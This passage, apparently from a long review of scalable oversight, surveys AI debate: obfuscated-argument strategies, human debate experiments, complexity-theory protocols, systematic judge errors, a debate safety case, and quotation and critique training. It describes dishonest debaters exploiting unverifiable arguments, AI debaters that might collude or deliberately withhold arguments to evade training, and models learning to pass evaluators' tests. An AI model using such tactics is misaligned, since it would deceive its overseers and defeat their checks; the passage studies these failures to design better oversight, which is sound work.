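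Barnes and Christiano could build arguments of this kind for all the physics problems they had been studying, and they found no reliable way to tell them from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long. They partly wrote out two, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. Judges would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a final claim to side with the honest debater.

Judges can't solve this problem by rejecting every argument that is too long to check. If they did, the dishonest debater could defeat a sound proof by saying that it must contain a mistake somewhere, which is also what the honest debater says about a false proof. Judges could tell the two proofs apart by checking every step, but if they were able to do that, they wouldn't need a debate.

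Barnes and Christiano concluded that seeing a small part of an argument justifies trust in the whole only if the debaters can find the flaws, or if the argument is small or robust enough for random checks to suffice. Many important judgements don't meet either condition. Experts can often be 90% sure of something from long experience without being able to write out steps that a layperson could verify.

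The evidence that people win debates this way is weaker than the reasoning behind the claim. Barnes told AXRP that the team had not robustly shown this in experiments. They had written some of these arguments, reviewed them, and judged that a debater could get good at producing them with practice. Irving made a stronger claim in 2026, telling 80,000 Hours that this was one of the winning strategies in the experiments and that there was still no good solution. By then, theorists had designed protocols meant to avoid the problem, but these depend on extra assumptions.

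### Debates about short stories

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) at New York University tested debate on reading questions from QuALITY, the dataset of long stories that Bowman's team also used. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, they hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong.

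The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They had 90 seconds with the full story, far too little to read it. Some questions came with nothing else, some with the quotations for both answers, and some with the quotations and the arguments. The researchers sorted the questions into three groups by how they had picked the wrong answer, and the same order appeared in every group:

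- with the story alone, judges were right 63% to 70% of the time
- with quotations, 72% to 74%
- with quotations and arguments, 68% to 72%

The quotations helped, but the arguments added nothing. Judges also slightly preferred longer arguments, although arguments for right and wrong answers were equally long on average. Of the 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them because they were misleading.

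A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), tested whether the arguments would help if each one received a reply. Freelance writers wrote the replies. The researchers hired 32 judges, kept the better-performing half, and gave them five minutes per judgement. Judges could decline to answer. When the payments only mildly encouraged them to do so, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with the opening arguments and 72.2% with both the arguments and the replies. None of these differences was statistically significant. Weak writing doesn't seem to explain the lack of improvement, since the researchers rated every type of argument above 7 out of 10 on average and found that at least 85% of the replies clearly addressed the opposing argument.

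A year later, Michael and colleagues got a better result from the same dataset. Their judges saw only what the debaters wrote and quoted. Twelve of the 19 participants were student debaters, and six belonged to the research team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies, which had a single expert. The difference was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). The researchers estimated that flawed questions limited the highest possible accuracy to about 92.5%.

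Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. Under the study's scoring rule, a judge who gave even odds and stopped immediately would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so consultancies scored worse on average than having no conversation. Dishonest consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time.

Some judges were much better than others. The top two got all 36 of their debates right, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90%. This fits the idea that debate depends on the judge's ability, but it doesn't show that debate harmed weaker judges, because nobody could have answered the questions without help.

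Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of wrong verdicts. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. The most common problem in mistaken consultancies, at 52%, was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. These percentages come from only about 25 mistakes in each condition.

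### Why debate helped in one study and not the others

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for 5 minutes | Only what debaters quoted |
| Length of exchange | One argument each | Argument and reply | Until the judge stopped it |
| Judge could ask questions | No | No | Yes |
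| Accuracy with debate | 68–72% | 72.2% | 84% |
| Compared with | Quotations only, 72–74% | Quotations only, 74.8% | One expert, 74% |

The results conflict less than the papers' titles and conclusions suggest, because the comparisons differ. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help judges who already have the quotations from both sides. Michael and colleagues tested whether judges do better with two opposed experts than with one, and had no group of judges who saw only quotations. Their debates might have helped mainly because each side quoted passages the other would have left out.

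Access to the story probably explains part of the gap. A judge who can search the text may learn more by skimming it than by reading two arguments, one of which is a lie, while a judge who can't see the text has to rely on the debaters. The amount of quotation can't explain why debate beat consultancy, because debaters revealed less of the story on average (3.5%) than consultants did (5.8%). A consultant has no opponent with a reason to quote the passages that hurt the consultant's case.

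Michael and colleagues also attribute their result to the length of their debates. Debaters never knew which round would be the last, so an opponent might get the chance to answer any lie. A quarter of the mistaken verdicts in debates came after a single round, before anyone could reply, but this means little without knowing how many correct verdicts came equally early. Other evidence suggests that length matters less. The extra turn made no difference in the two-turn experiment, and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used models as debaters, judges were equally accurate after one turn and after two. Neither experiment tested debates without a fixed number of turns.

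Letting judges ask questions should help because debaters can't correct a misunderstanding they don't know about, as Irving and Askell's computer science debates showed. But questions alone aren't enough, since judges in consultancies could ask them too and still did worse. To separate these explanations, someone would have to rerun the story debates with a silent judge, or with a fixed number of rounds, and change nothing else.

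Michael and colleagues saw no serious trouble from obfuscated arguments. Of the debates their judges got wrong, only 4% were hard for an attentive judge to follow. The protocol did well because the judges lacked only the text of a story, and a few quotations they knew were genuine could often settle what happened in it. Obfuscated arguments turned up when judges lacked the concepts, since no quotation can settle a physics problem for someone who doesn't understand displacement.

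### From human debaters to stronger models

If a person can use a trick to win dishonestly, a more capable model probably can too, and the model may also find tricks that no person thought of. Human experiments are therefore better at ruling out a protocol than at approving one, and Irving and Askell expected negative results to be easier to believe than positive ones. Barnes said on the AXRP podcast that human tests were unlikely to provide strong assurance about powerful systems, and hoped for principled arguments that a given rule excludes a whole class of dishonest strategies.

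Debate might still work with models even if it fails with people. Human debaters differ in skill, much as lawyers do in court, whereas a model can argue against an equally skilled copy of itself. A model can also undergo real cross-examination. Barnes thought the dismal state of political debate was only weak evidence against the method, because hardly anyone has tried to design debates to reward the truth.

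A particular weakness of these experiments is that people may lie badly because they dislike it or have had little practice. This makes honesty look like a stronger strategy than it is. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their debaters might have missed a dishonest strategy that could defeat the protocol, or might have given up too easily.

The best evidence about the effect of skill comes from the same study, which also tested GPT-4 in the experts' roles. Accuracy with GPT-4 was 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies, compared with 84% and 74% with people. Supporters of debate would hope for this pattern, in which more skilled speakers make debate more reliable and a lone adviser more dangerous. However, neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from either human one. GPT-4 was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. When it argued alone, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended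 the wrong answer and only 74% if it defended the right one. GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may be part of the reason, in which case the comparison reflects more than a difference in skill.

We can only guess whether that trend would continue in models that argue better than any person. Irving told 80,000 Hours that behaviour could change abruptly as models pass human level, and that all the existing evidence comes from below that level. Irving and Askell thought a finding that one form of debate is reliably better than another was more likely to carry over to advanced systems than a finding that a single form leads judges to the truth. By that reasoning, debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy is more likely to carry over than the 84% accuracy figure, provided that other researchers can reproduce the advantage on questions that a quotation can't settle.

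## Mathematical results on what a limited judge can verify

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, can supply the kind of principled argument Barnes hoped for. Theorists replace the human judge with a simple program, specify what the debaters can do, and prove which questions the judge will decide correctly.

### A hurried judge and unlimited debaters

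In "AI safety via debate", the judge is any program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the number of steps grows as the square or cube of the length, doubling the length multiplies the work by four or eight. If each extra symbol doubled the work instead, even a question of 100 symbols would take too long to process in practice.

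| What the judge receives | Questions the judge can decide | Name of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Those it can work out alone in polynomial time | P |
| One explanation that nobody challenges | Those where a "yes" comes with evidence it can check in polynomial time | NP |
| A debate whose number of turns grows polynomially | Those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

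Whether a 600-digit number has a factor below some value is a question in NP. The judge may have no quick way to find such a factor, but if a model names one, the judge can check it with a single division. Irving and colleagues compared NP to reinforcement learning with one agent, which includes RLHF. The model can find answers that people couldn't, but people must be able to recognise a good answer.

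Some questions have no short piece of evidence. To prove that White can force a win in a board game with a limit on turns, a model would have to give a reply to every move by Black, then to every move after that. A debate avoids writing all this out, because Alice can play White while Bob plays Black, and the judge only has to apply the rules at the end. In symbols, Alice's claim about a question *q* is true when

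∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

Alice can win if she has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (*x*₁), she has a further statement *x*₂, and so on, until the judge *H* accepts. Every question in PSPACE can be written in this form with a polynomial-time judge, so debate with optimal play answers all of them. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP.

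Suppose a calculation starts from a known number and applies the same rule 1,024 times: multiply by 3, add 7 and keep the last six digits. Alice and Bob give different final results, and the judge has time to check one step. Alice states her value at step 512. If Bob accepts it, they agree at step 512 and disagree at step 1,024, so the dispute lies in the second half. If he rejects it, the dispute lies in the first half. Alice then states her value at the middle of the disputed half, and they repeat the process.

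If Alice's values are right up to step 699 and wrong from step 700, she has to state her values at steps 512, 768, 640, 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699, in that order. After ten halvings, the debaters agree about step 699 and disagree about step 700. The judge applies the rule once and sees who is right. Alice gains nothing by lying at a different step, because the disputed stretch always begins with a value both accept and ends with one they dispute.

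A calculation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would need only 100 halvings, so the extra length adds little to the judge's work. But Bob has to know the right value at each midpoint, and a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years to work those values out. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Without that power, Bob can lose to an obfuscated argument, as the honest debater did in Barnes and Christiano's example of the two primes.

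The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that both sides play perfectly. The theorist may choose a suitable judge program for each problem, whereas developers have to work with the people they can hire. The halving method also fails for a process with random steps. Irving and colleagues called the results analogies and did not expect practical learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE. The analogy supports the narrower claim that a weak judge need not by itself limit what the debaters can be trained to do.

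Cross-examination, in which one debater questions a saved copy of the other, expands the class of questions the judge can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). A "yes" answer to a question in NEXP has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Such a proof is too long to write down, but if the copy always gives the same answer about a given line, regardless of what was asked before, the judge can treat the copy as the proof and look up a few lines.

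### How much the judge has to read

A polynomial-time check can still take a person far too long. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of deciding correctly. The debate itself can be as long as the debaters like.

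Their method has one debater write out everything. Suppose a circuit of *s* logic gates computes the answer. Alice lists the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's message, which takes log₂ *s* bits, then the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. The total is

log₂ *s* + 3

For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits.

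The same trick works on the judge. In any debate that a polynomial-time judge can decide, Alice can write out the judge's whole calculation and Bob can point to one bad step. The judge then has to read only a constant multiple of log *n* bits, where *n* is the length of the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that the questions decidable with so little reading are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a fixed table of hints for each question length. They also proved that no judge can read much less when the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question. A judge who reads *k* bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach at most about 2ᵏ different positions, so such an answer requires reading at least log₂ *n* bits. Choosing positions at random doesn't lower this minimum much.

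Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the judge needs around 20 queries for a question of a million bits, however hard the problem. Strictly, 20 is the minimum. If the original judge's calculation takes a circuit of *n*³ gates, their formula gives 63, which is still tiny. The larger doubt is whether so few queries would mean little work for a person. Reading a bit and checking a logic gate takes no understanding, but a person who looks at one line of a long legal argument has to know what its terms mean and what came before. The result also requires debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether the number of queries stays logarithmic when their power is limited.

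### Honest debaters with limited time

In *Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (2024), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras dropped the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. They considered questions that a polynomial-time procedure could settle if it could consult a person whenever it needed to. Such a procedure might be a fixed method for reviewing a study, with thousands of points at which a person must judge whether a choice was reasonable. They proved that the honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a dishonest debater that does exponentially more. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge need only a feasible amount of work.

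Alice carries out the whole procedure in writing and fills in the answer a person would give at each point. Bob runs the same procedure, compares the two records line by line, and points to a line where they differ. The judge checks that line and needs to consult a person only about it. Alice can't succeed with an obfuscated argument, because she can't assert, for example, that a number has no factor in some range without writing out the work that shows it. The protocols also allow for people who answer the same question differently on different days, provided that small changes in the probabilities of their answers don't change the result much.

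So the human does very little, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument. For a large software change, according to the later prover-estimator paper, the model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers an argument with *d* levels in which each claim rests on *q* subclaims. The protocol needs only one human query, but the running time is still proportional to *q*ᵈ. With 99 subclaims per claim and five levels, *q*ᵈ is about 9.5 billion.

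Debaters can save this work by developing only the branch in dispute, as in the halving example, but that is also what lets obfuscated arguments in. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the branching and changed who has to find the flaw. Alice is the *prover* and Bob is the *estimator*:

1. Alice answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims.
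2. Bob gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves to that subclaim, which Alice breaks down in the same way.
5. When a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it. If Alice hasn't shown that Bob's probabilities were wrong, Bob wins.

In Barnes and Christiano's example, Alice supports a false answer *F* with two statements, "*A* is true" and "if *A* is true, then *F* is true". In the older kind of debate, Bob had to say which statement was false, but now he gives each a 50% probability. Alice knows no more about *A* than he does, so she can't tell which of his probabilities is too low, and on average she gains nothing by guessing. If her argument were sound and she knew both statements to be true, she could prove Bob wrong on either one.

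Bob doesn't need to know the truth for this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, with not much more computation than Alice uses, he can always find probabilities that she can't tell from the truth. He finds them by repeatedly playing Alice against herself, so her strategy has to be fixed before he works out his. Game theorists call the result a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, where one player commits first and the other responds. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over many questions, so she might get away with a lie on a few of them.

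### Arguments that break too easily

The drawback of this protocol is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. Consider an argument with 1,024 steps that supports its conclusion only if every step is true. If exactly one step is false and nobody knows which, each step has a 99.9% chance of being true, but the conclusion is certainly false. If all the steps are true, a dishonest Bob can still give each one a 99.9% chance and deny the conclusion. Alice is right, but she can only show that his estimate for any one step is off by a tenth of a percentage point.

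Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of individual subclaims must not have a large effect on whether the conclusion is true. An argument from many separate lines of evidence can be stable, but a long chain of deductions usually isn't. They argue that the requirement is natural where people make fuzzy judgements, because we should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on hundreds of imprecise judgements all being right. Alice needs only one stable argument. If she has none, the protocol rejects her claim, which makes the protocol less useful but no less safe, because an honest Bob still wins against false claims.

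Irving has also emphasised that Alice must know how to answer the subclaims correctly. Without this requirement, stability would mean little, because a mathematician can rewrite almost any problem so that its answer is spread over a huge number of redundant pieces. The rewritten argument would be stable even though Alice couldn't answer the pieces.

The main theorem in an early version of the prover-estimator paper was wrong because it defined stability using conditional probabilities (the chance of one subclaim given others). The corrected version of July 2026 uses the probability of each subclaim separately. Three of the paper's six authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the mistake. In October they published a new protocol with Brown-Cohen that covers the same class of problems and is easier to follow.

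In their example, an AI agent has written a social science paper, and the debaters dispute whether a statistical assumption is justified. They agree to accept the assumption if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Suppose Alice says that 66 do. If there is actually no such majority, at least 17 of her 66 papers must be incorrect or fail to support the assumption. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding one.

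If Alice says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, her conclusion fails if even one of those 50 doesn't, and a random pick from them would find that paper one time in 50. The new protocol lets Bob object that the argument is too *sensitive*, and Alice loses at once. Otherwise, the debate continues on the paper he picked. Alice breaks her claim about that paper into smaller claims, and after *d* levels a person checks whatever is left.

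Li and colleagues measure sensitivity for any rule of combination by giving each subclaim a weight of zero or more. Any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ, is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. For 66 papers out of 99, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. In a chain where all *n* steps must be true, each step gets a weight of 1, so ρ equals *n*.

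Bob picks subclaims in proportion to these weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, the subclaims she has lied about form a set whose reversal changes the conclusion, so their weight is at least 1 out of a total of ρ. Bob therefore hits a lie with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, and Alice loses the whole debate with probability at least

ρ⁻ᵈ

An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss shows that she is dishonest or lacks such an argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, Alice loses about one debate in 1,024 when she defends a false claim. Roughly 3,000 debates, each ending in one human check, would catch the false claim 95% of the time. That is far fewer checks than going through all 9.5 billion pieces, but it is still a lot of human work for one question.

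This guarantee is stronger than the prover-estimator one. It holds for every question separately, and each debater's honest strategy works whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. Bob also has to understand only how the argument fits together, without having to detect lies.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a *black box*, which answers questions but whose inner workings can't be used. When every way of breaking down a claim has a sensitivity of at least ρ at each of *d* levels, any reliable checker has to ask a number of questions proportional to ρᵈ. Theorists have escaped similar limits by using the internal structure of a calculation, but doing that here would require something like reading the code of human judgement. As long as human judgement is treated as a black box, better rules alone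 won't make up for fragile arguments, and researchers will have to find more robust ones.

Sturdy arguments may be hard to find in the work that matters most to safety. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper on handing alignment research to AI agents, argues that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. In the example above, all 66 supporting papers might use the same flawed dataset. They would then count as roughly one piece of evidence, and a majority vote would be the wrong rule. Bob can't correct this by sampling, because he tests only the subclaims and not the rule for combining them.

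### When people share the same mistake

All of these theorems also assume that the person at the end of the debate gives correct answers. A protocol could correct for random mistakes by asking several people, but asking more people doesn't remove a mistake that most of them share. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, noted that the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both identify such errors as a weak point in their research on debate.

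Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. The added rule, *Bob rejection*, lets Bob choose a set of questions no larger than that fraction. Whenever the debate consults a person about a question in the set, Bob can replace the answer with anything he likes. If both debaters have unlimited power, Alice wins only if she has an argument that holds whichever set Bob chooses, which means it also holds despite the real errors.

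The fraction is hard to define because it depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters choose which questions reach the judge. If they learn to steer every debate into that 1%, the judge could be wrong every time. Researchers can observe the questions that trained debaters produce, but would then have to assume that people are mostly right about them, however strange the questions are.

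Bob's set covers too many possible questions to write down. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, just after he sees the question. Cliff says whether to reject each human answer, and researchers reset him after every use so that his choices stay consistent. They can test him on random questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. But Cliff must work out his whole policy in advance, and Irving knew of no good way to let him build it up during the debate.

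Wei Dai, commenting on the post, doubted that many arguments would survive this rule. Dai imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that correctly reports whether any computer program will eventually stop, then debating whether one particular program does. Only a tiny share of questions about all programs are relevant to that one, so Bob could override all the relevant ones. Alice would win only if she could prove the answer without the oracle. Dai also asked whether Bob chooses his set after seeing the question, and in the version with Cliff he does. The objection is strong for any question that depends on a small, specialised body of knowledge, because a mistake there could be rare overall and still decide the debate.

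Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when many questions have no known right answer. A commenter in the thread suggested comparing ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. The commenter also suggested raising ε until the system stops making useful progress and then reducing it slightly. That would base the safety margin on what developers can tolerate, which the commenter admitted "isn't amazing".

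The usual gain from replacing one judge with a jury's majority vote depends on the judges' mistakes being unrelated. Suppose each judge has a 90% chance of being right on 85% of questions, but a common misconception reduces that chance to 20% on the other 15%.

| | One judge | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions (85%) | 90% | 99.7% |
| Questions with a common misconception (15%) | 20% | 3% |
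| All questions | 79.5% | 85% |

If all mistakes were independent, a majority of seven such judges would be right 96% of the time. Because some mistakes are shared here, the majority is right only 85% of the time, and adding more judges doesn't help. A jury can even help a dishonest debater who knows where the misconceptions are, because a majority will almost always hold the misconception, whereas a single judge might not. Juries therefore protect against random error, but they protect against shared error only if their members get different things wrong. For juries of AI judges drawn from a single model, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that assuming independent errors typically mispredicted accuracy by eight or nine percentage points. Allowing for correlated errors reduced the misprediction to less than one point.

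Training may make shared errors more common in the cases that reach the judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation leaves the mistakes reviewers are least likely to catch, much as Wen and colleagues' models learned to write code that passed their evaluators' tests.

### What a safety case would have to assume

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what developers would need, in addition to a theorem, before they could rely on debate. The work comes from the UK AI Security Institute, and it treats debate as a way to train a model to be honest. Its main assumptions are:

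- **Exploration.** Training must try enough strategies that the debaters actually find the good arguments and the good objections. A theorem about optimal play is no use if the models settle into something worse.
- **Obfuscated arguments.** Developers need a protocol that defeats them, or evidence that they don't arise in the intended work.
- **Good human input.** The people who judge the debates must be right often enough, and on the right questions.
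- **Continued training.** A model that was honest in training may change when it meets new situations, so training has to continue while people use it.
- **Low stakes per error.** Some dishonest answers will get through, so no single one may be able to cause a disaster.

The protocols of Brown-Cohen, Li and their colleagues address the second assumption for stable arguments, and Irving's rejection rule partly addresses the third. Exploration is a different kind of problem, because a capable model might deliberately avoid trying some arguments so that training never rewards them. *Can We Trust the Judge* describes the safety case's proposed defence, which is to freeze Alice and train Bob specifically to find flaws in her answers that a human judge might miss. This training encourages Bob to find such flaws but doesn't guarantee that he will.

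The last assumption also means the argument can't justify using debate to approve a single action that would be catastrophic if the verdict were wrong. The argument could apply to an AI research assistant whose errors accumulate slowly enough for people to notice them and retrain it.

### Yudkowsky and Irving on superhuman systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long argued that superhuman AI is likely to destroy humanity, debated scalable oversight with Irving for 90 minutes at ILIAD III, an alignment theory conference, in August 2026. Yudkowsky opened by saying that aligning superhuman systems is beyond current human institutions and anything close to them (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving, by then chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution, indicated strong disagreement.

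Yudkowsky had already argued against schemes like debate in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He argued that sufficiently intelligent systems could reason about each other's code well enough to coordinate, so people trying to play two AIs against each other would really face a single opponent. This challenges the assumption that debate is zero-sum. If both models care more about something outside the game, such as getting people to approve a plan that gives AI systems more power, both may prefer that one of them keeps quiet. Yudkowsky also argued that human raters make regular, predictable errors, and that a system trained on their ratings learns to produce those errors. Every theorem about debate assumes that the players try to win, and most assume that the judge's answers are correct.

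Irving's best answer comes from the safety case and the protocols themselves. Whenever Bob lets a false claim pass, he gives up a win, and training rewards any change that makes him take it. Training therefore constantly pushes against collusion, and developers can strengthen that push by freezing Alice and training Bob against her. The protocols also don't require the judge to be nearly as capable as the debaters, so a large capability gap doesn't by itself make them fail. And if people's errors are limited, theorists can try to design rules that tolerate them, as Bob rejection does.

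Irving's reply is persuasive for models whose behaviour training still shapes. It is much weaker for two models that already understand the training process and hold back together, because training can reward Bob only for objections he makes. The reply therefore depends on the exploration assumption, and the safety case offers a method for meeting that assumption but no proof that it holds.

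## Training models to give quotations, critiques and readable solutions

Real models have to learn to write useful explanations, unlike the players in theorems about debate, who already argue perfectly. Between 2022 and 2024, DeepMind and OpenAI trained models to write quotations that back up an answer, critiques that point out its flaws, and solutions that a weaker reader can check. All three projects paid people to rate the results. DeepMind asked raters whether a quotation convinced them. OpenAI's critique project counted the flaws people found with and without a model's critiques, and its solutions project measured how well people could tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

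### Quotations

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model trained to back up each answer with a quotation from the web. GopherCite sends the question to Google Search, reads the resulting pages and writes up to 64 answers, each with a page title and a quotation. While the model is quoting, software restricts it to text that appears on the page, so every quotation is genuine. A reward model scores the answers, and the reader sees the one with the highest score.

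The training ran in a loop:

1. The researchers showed Gopher, the underlying model with 280 billion parameters, a few examples and had it write tens of thousands of answers with quotations. Raters picked out the good ones, which gave a training set of about 5,000.
2. The researchers trained Gopher to imitate these.
3. Raters compared pairs of answers to the same question, and the researchers trained the reward model on their choices. The final training set had about 33,000 rated pairs.
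4. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model against the reward model.
5. Raters judged answers from the new model, and the loop began again.

The team went through this loop four times with short factual questions and twice more with questions that call for an explanation.

Raters judged whether each answer was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable reply in conversation, and whether it was *supported*, meaning that the quotation alone was enough to convince them the whole answer was true. An answer did not count as supported if the rater knew it was false. Raters then chose the answer they preferred. The table gives the share of answers they found both plausible and supported.

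| Version | Short factual questions | Questions needing an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation, best of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 answers | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Human answer and evidence | 83.5% | not tested |

The test sets had only 115 and 121 questions, so the margins of error for the best versions are six or seven points. Choosing among many answers helped more than reinforcement learning did.

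GopherCite can also reply "I don't know" when its best answer scores below a threshold. When it declined just under a third of the questions, the share of plausible and supported answers among the rest rose to 90% for factual questions and 80% for explanations. The 90% is higher than the share for human answers, but the humans answered every question.

The score predicts what raters will like, so declining to answer when it is low can remove answers with weak quotations but not false answers with convincing ones. Menick and colleagues looked for such false answers with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were rated truthful against the dataset's own list of correct answers. At least 37% of the answers were therefore untrue even though their quotations satisfied raters. Gopher without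 quotations was truthful more often (31%), but its answers were both truthful and informative about as often as GopherCite's.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Having to support answers with quotes encourages such mistakes, because few web pages mention that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, which leaves the model little to quote for a truthful answer.

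A quotation can also be accurate but misleading. A model could quote one study and leave out several that failed to replicate it. The reward model was given only the chosen quotation, as a user would be, so it could not penalise the omission. Menick and colleagues suggested adding an opponent that quotes evidence against the claim, as in debate. Some true claims also have no suitable quotation. To show that no US president was an AI researcher, for example, GopherCite would have to list every president's occupation. Menick and colleagues did not try to ensure that the quotation was the model's actual reason for its answer.

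By 2025 developers were training "deep research" agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They used another model for the checking that human raters had done for GopherCite. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a model judge scores each claim in the report, giving 1 point if the cited passages fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. A claim without a citation loses the point only if the judge classifies it as needing one. Several passages can support one claim, whereas GopherCite used a single quotation for the whole answer.

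*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a similar reward. Its instructions let the judge rate a claim "fully supported" if the passage backs up most of the information in it, so a claim with one false detail could earn full marks. Model judges make it practical to check every claim in a long report. But like GopherCite's raters, they check whether the passage supports the claim, so they can approve a false claim if the passage supports it.

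Readers also care about where citations appear. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) asked people which sentence in a pair needed a citation more, using 5,192 Wikipedia sentences. Models agreed with people only a little over 60% of the time on average. They too rarely chose sentences with numbers or people's names, which are often the details a reader would most want to check. Training on people's choices improved agreement by 5.76% on average.

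### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to find flaws in summaries. Contractors first wrote summaries that each covered one aspect of a text, and a model learned to do the same. Contractors then wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and the researchers trained a new model on both tasks. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. Later, contractors judged whether the model's critiques were valid and helpful. The model learned only by imitating people, without reinforcement learning.

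To test the critiques, the researchers asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary. Some worked without help, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the model, from people doing the task honestly, and from people who had deliberately included a hard-to-spot flaw.

People who were shown model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone, and found the deliberate flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27%. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but some were more serious.

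The researchers checked whether people listed more flaws simply because they accepted whatever the model suggested. They asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge each criticism, and the writers considered 71% valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't. People with help listed more criticisms overall, so the number of invalid ones per summary rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4, while the number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

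The task was easy, since people needed at most about ten minutes to evaluate a summary without help. The result shows that critiques can help people notice flaws they would otherwise miss, but not that critiques help when people can't judge them.

### Flaws a model recognises but doesn't state

A critic is of limited use if it can detect a bad answer but doesn't explain what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues tested for this by having a model write two answers to the same question, then comparing two ways of choosing the better one. The first was to pick the answer that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. The second was to have the model critique both answers and pick the one whose critique a person judged less serious. If the model's estimates lead to better choices than its critiques do, the model is detecting flaws that its critiques don't explain.

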